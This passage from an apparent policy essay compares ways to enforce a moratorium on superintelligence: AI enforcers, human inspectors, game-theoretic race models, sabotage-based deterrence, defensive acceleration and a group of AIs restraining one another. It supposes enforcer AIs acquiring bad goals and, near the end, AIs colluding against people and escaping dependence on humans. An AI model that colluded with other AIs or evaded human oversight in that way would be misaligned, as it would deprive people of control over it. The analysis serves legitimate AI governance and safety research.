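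The choice also depends on how long the moratorium lasts. An unbounded enforcer's goals are mostly settled when its builders switch it on, but somebody can try to capture a bounded one at any time. A 10% chance of capture every decade becomes about 65% over a century, so a bounded enforcer is better suited to a moratorium of ten or twenty years. An unbounded enforcer could last longer, but its mistakes would also last longer.

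### A moratorium enforced by people

A moratorium run by human institutions has no powerful AI whose goals could go wrong, so the first factor in the model disappears. If the inspectorate had the same 10% chance of capture, it would need to be only 68% effective to match the bounded enforcer's 61.2%. An AI therefore has to be considerably better than people at stopping breaches to make up for the risk that its goals go wrong.

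Scher and colleagues wrote in a July 2026 conference paper that their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it today, but that progress in AI could weaken it and the political will for it does not yet exist. Under *Article IX* of a similar draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, human auditors work inside selected high-risk organisations, and an Executive Council receives their findings. The penalties could still be severe, and a talk about Scher and colleagues' proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, covers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure.

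The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a more gradual version. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called the plan a proposal, not a prediction.

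In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A seeks to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power with verification systems that mostly don't exist. By the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule, yet the plan allows roughly three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the bodies that settle disputes. These objections are fair, but they apply at least as strongly to an AI leviathan, which would need much of the same monitoring as well as an AI that nobody knows how to build safely.

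Some of the preparation could begin without a treaty. IFP, a think tank, recommended in 2026 that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That work would help both human inspectors and an AI that only detected breaches.

### When states would choose a moratorium

How strong an enforcer has to be depends on how much states want to break the rules. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The model defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down for safety always makes a state less secure, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. But this result follows almost entirely from the definition of security, which leaves out the harm from losing control of the AI.

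*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that harm. In its model, which had not been peer reviewed, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states. C is the size of that harm, relative to a value of 1 for a safe victory.

The formulas give two thresholds for C if the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. When C is below about 1.6, each state races even if its rival pauses. When C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, each prefers to pause as long as the other does too.

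An enforcer that can overpower states is most useful when C is below 1.6, because states in that range have to be forced to pause. Between the thresholds, states mainly need reassurance, which inspectors or an AI detector could provide. Greater uncertainty makes a pause more attractive, and doubling it lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state with a large enough lead to win an even race 95% of the time pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival keeps racing unless C is at least 3.9.

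The model fits a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, because in its equations two states that both pause still finish the race safely, and one of them wins. The values of C also represent what governments believe, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they concede that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. They also accept that problems of trust and verification could block a moratorium that both sides wanted.

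Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which states want mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even crude verification might be enough. But that threshold rises to 50% if racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2.

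Monitoring that reveals a breach can also reveal military secrets, a risk these payoffs leave out. Katzke and Futerman expect this risk to be manageable for superintelligence projects, because they would look different from most civilian AI and states could keep their data centres apart from military ones. They acknowledge that this would change if training no longer needed very large sites.

Gan adds the passage of time to the model. Two states pause, and either may secretly start again. If the other finds out soon enough, it resumes its own programme and the cheat loses its advantage, so the agreement needs no enforcer. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a state, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to deter cheating. The earlier example required 90% because the payoff from successful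 cheating was much larger relative to the value of complying.

Even this modest deterrence gets more expensive during the pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project started later needs less time to catch up. In Gan's main example, the weaker state would need 12 months at first but less than seven after month 18.9. From then on, the necessary monitoring costs more than either state gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8. If the weaker state has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind, the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

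The exact dates depend on invented inputs, but the mechanism is plausible and gives AI a useful role. A detector that made monitoring cheaper could extend a moratorium without any power to punish. It is much less clear whether that would be enough for Plan A's five-year pause.

Deterring cheating is also different from preventing it. At the 32% detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut this to 5% at the start of the pause, the two states would need about eight times as much monitoring, more than four times what either would pay for. The remaining risk will be hard to accept for people who think a single breach could kill everyone, and it is the best argument in Gan's model for an enforcer that can do more than monitor.

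### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a central enforcer. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start by spying on it, then corrupt its training data, attack its cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, states would hesitate to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists to some extent.

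Proponents of a bounded enforcer reject both a voluntary moratorium and a monopoly. They expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force, since armed forces want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid. A state that tried to build a monopoly would invite attack, because satellites could see its data centres and nobody can currently defend such buildings against hypersonic missiles. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long.

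An unbounded AI leviathan that one state built alone would face the same danger. If rivals had a 40% chance of destroying it before it was ready, its chance of success would fall from 66.5% to 40%.

Judged by the success model, deterrence avoids some of the enforcer's risks because it has no shared AI whose goals could go wrong and no central command to capture. Its main weakness is that it may not be effective. States have to find a dangerous project, recognise it as dangerous and be willing to attack it, and any state might mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Dangerous projects would also get harder to find as algorithms improved.

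Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make the standoff safer, including data centres far from cities and a clear understanding of which actions would lead to which responses. They also suggest using AI inspectors that examine a site's code and report only whether the site is creating a destabilising model, since a human inspector might remember or leak other secrets. States could also share off-switches for one another's projects. With these additions, deterrence starts to look like a bounded enforcer with very little power of its own.

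Deterrence is less suitable for the long term. Convergence Analysis does not count nuclear deterrence as existential security because it depends on rational leaders, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their version of deterrence also requires dangerous AI to stay in the hands of rational actors. A standoff with a 3% chance of breaking down each year would have a 74% chance of lasting a decade but only a 5% chance of lasting a century. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend theirs to last for decades, so it is fairest to compare it with a temporary moratorium.

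They also want people to accept much less risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The invented 15% chance that the bounded enforcer has bad goals is 50,000 times as high. Compton's standard is a good reason not to switch on such an enforcer while waiting is safe. It is less helpful if every option is dangerous, because deterrence that might end in war would probably fail it too.

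### Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration is a strategy for making dangerous AI less harmful instead of preventing people from building it. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the term, and the idea draws on an earlier proposal by Bostrom. According to Convergence Analysis, governments could fund defensive research in fields such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI safety, reward companies that do such research, and ban some offensive technologies.

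This approach needs no single AI or agency that is stronger than everyone else, so there is much less to capture. It also lets people develop a technology once they have a defence against it. But companies build what is profitable, whether or not it helps defenders, and people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. A program that finds software flaws, for example, is useful to both. Better defences also offer little protection from the first transformative AI if it is capable enough to get around them.

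If defenders can't keep up unless everyone slows down offensive AI, states face the same temptation to cheat as under a moratorium. Convergence Analysis therefore suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another strategy than on its own.

Under the corrected test, investing in better defences could make it harder to justify gambling on a powerful enforcer. Suppose m is 0.2 and better defences reduce the chance that a failed moratorium ends in disaster from 75% to 40%. An enforcer would then be worth building only if its chance of having bad goals was below 32%, instead of 60%. The investment is useful even if the moratorium succeeds.

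### Many AIs restraining one another

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposed a different kind of "AI Leviathan", made up of many AIs that join to stop any one of them from taking over. His model is what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which weaker members of a group combine against a bully. People would take part too, and Hendrycks wanted engineers to build ways for AIs to cooperate openly before the need arose.

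With several AIs instead of one, a fault in one AI might not make the whole group fail. Suppose five equally strong AIs each have an independent 30% chance of bad goals, and the group fails if at least three do. The group's chance of failure is then about 16%. But AIs from similar developers, trained on similar data, may share faults. If each AI still has a 30% chance of bad goals, but there is a 20% chance of a fault that gives all five bad goals, the group's chance of failure rises to about 21%.

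Equal strength is also a demanding assumption because, as Hendrycks notes, power is often extremely concentrated. He says the group would be useless if one member were stronger than all the others combined. The chance of failure would then return to the strongest AI's 30%. His proposal is therefore hard to combine with an AI leviathan in the usual sense, which has to be stronger than everyone else.

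He also admits that helping AIs to cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against people, but he still thinks a group of AIs with different goals might plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI. He wants to prevent collusion by keeping the AIs dependent on humans. However, advanced AIs would need little that humans could offer, and competition would favour the AIs that escaped this dependence.

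The proposal also assumes that many advanced AIs already exist, which a moratorium is meant to prevent. It may be more useful as part of a bounded enforcer than as a replacement for one, because detectors that could not impose sanctions would do much less harm if they colluded.
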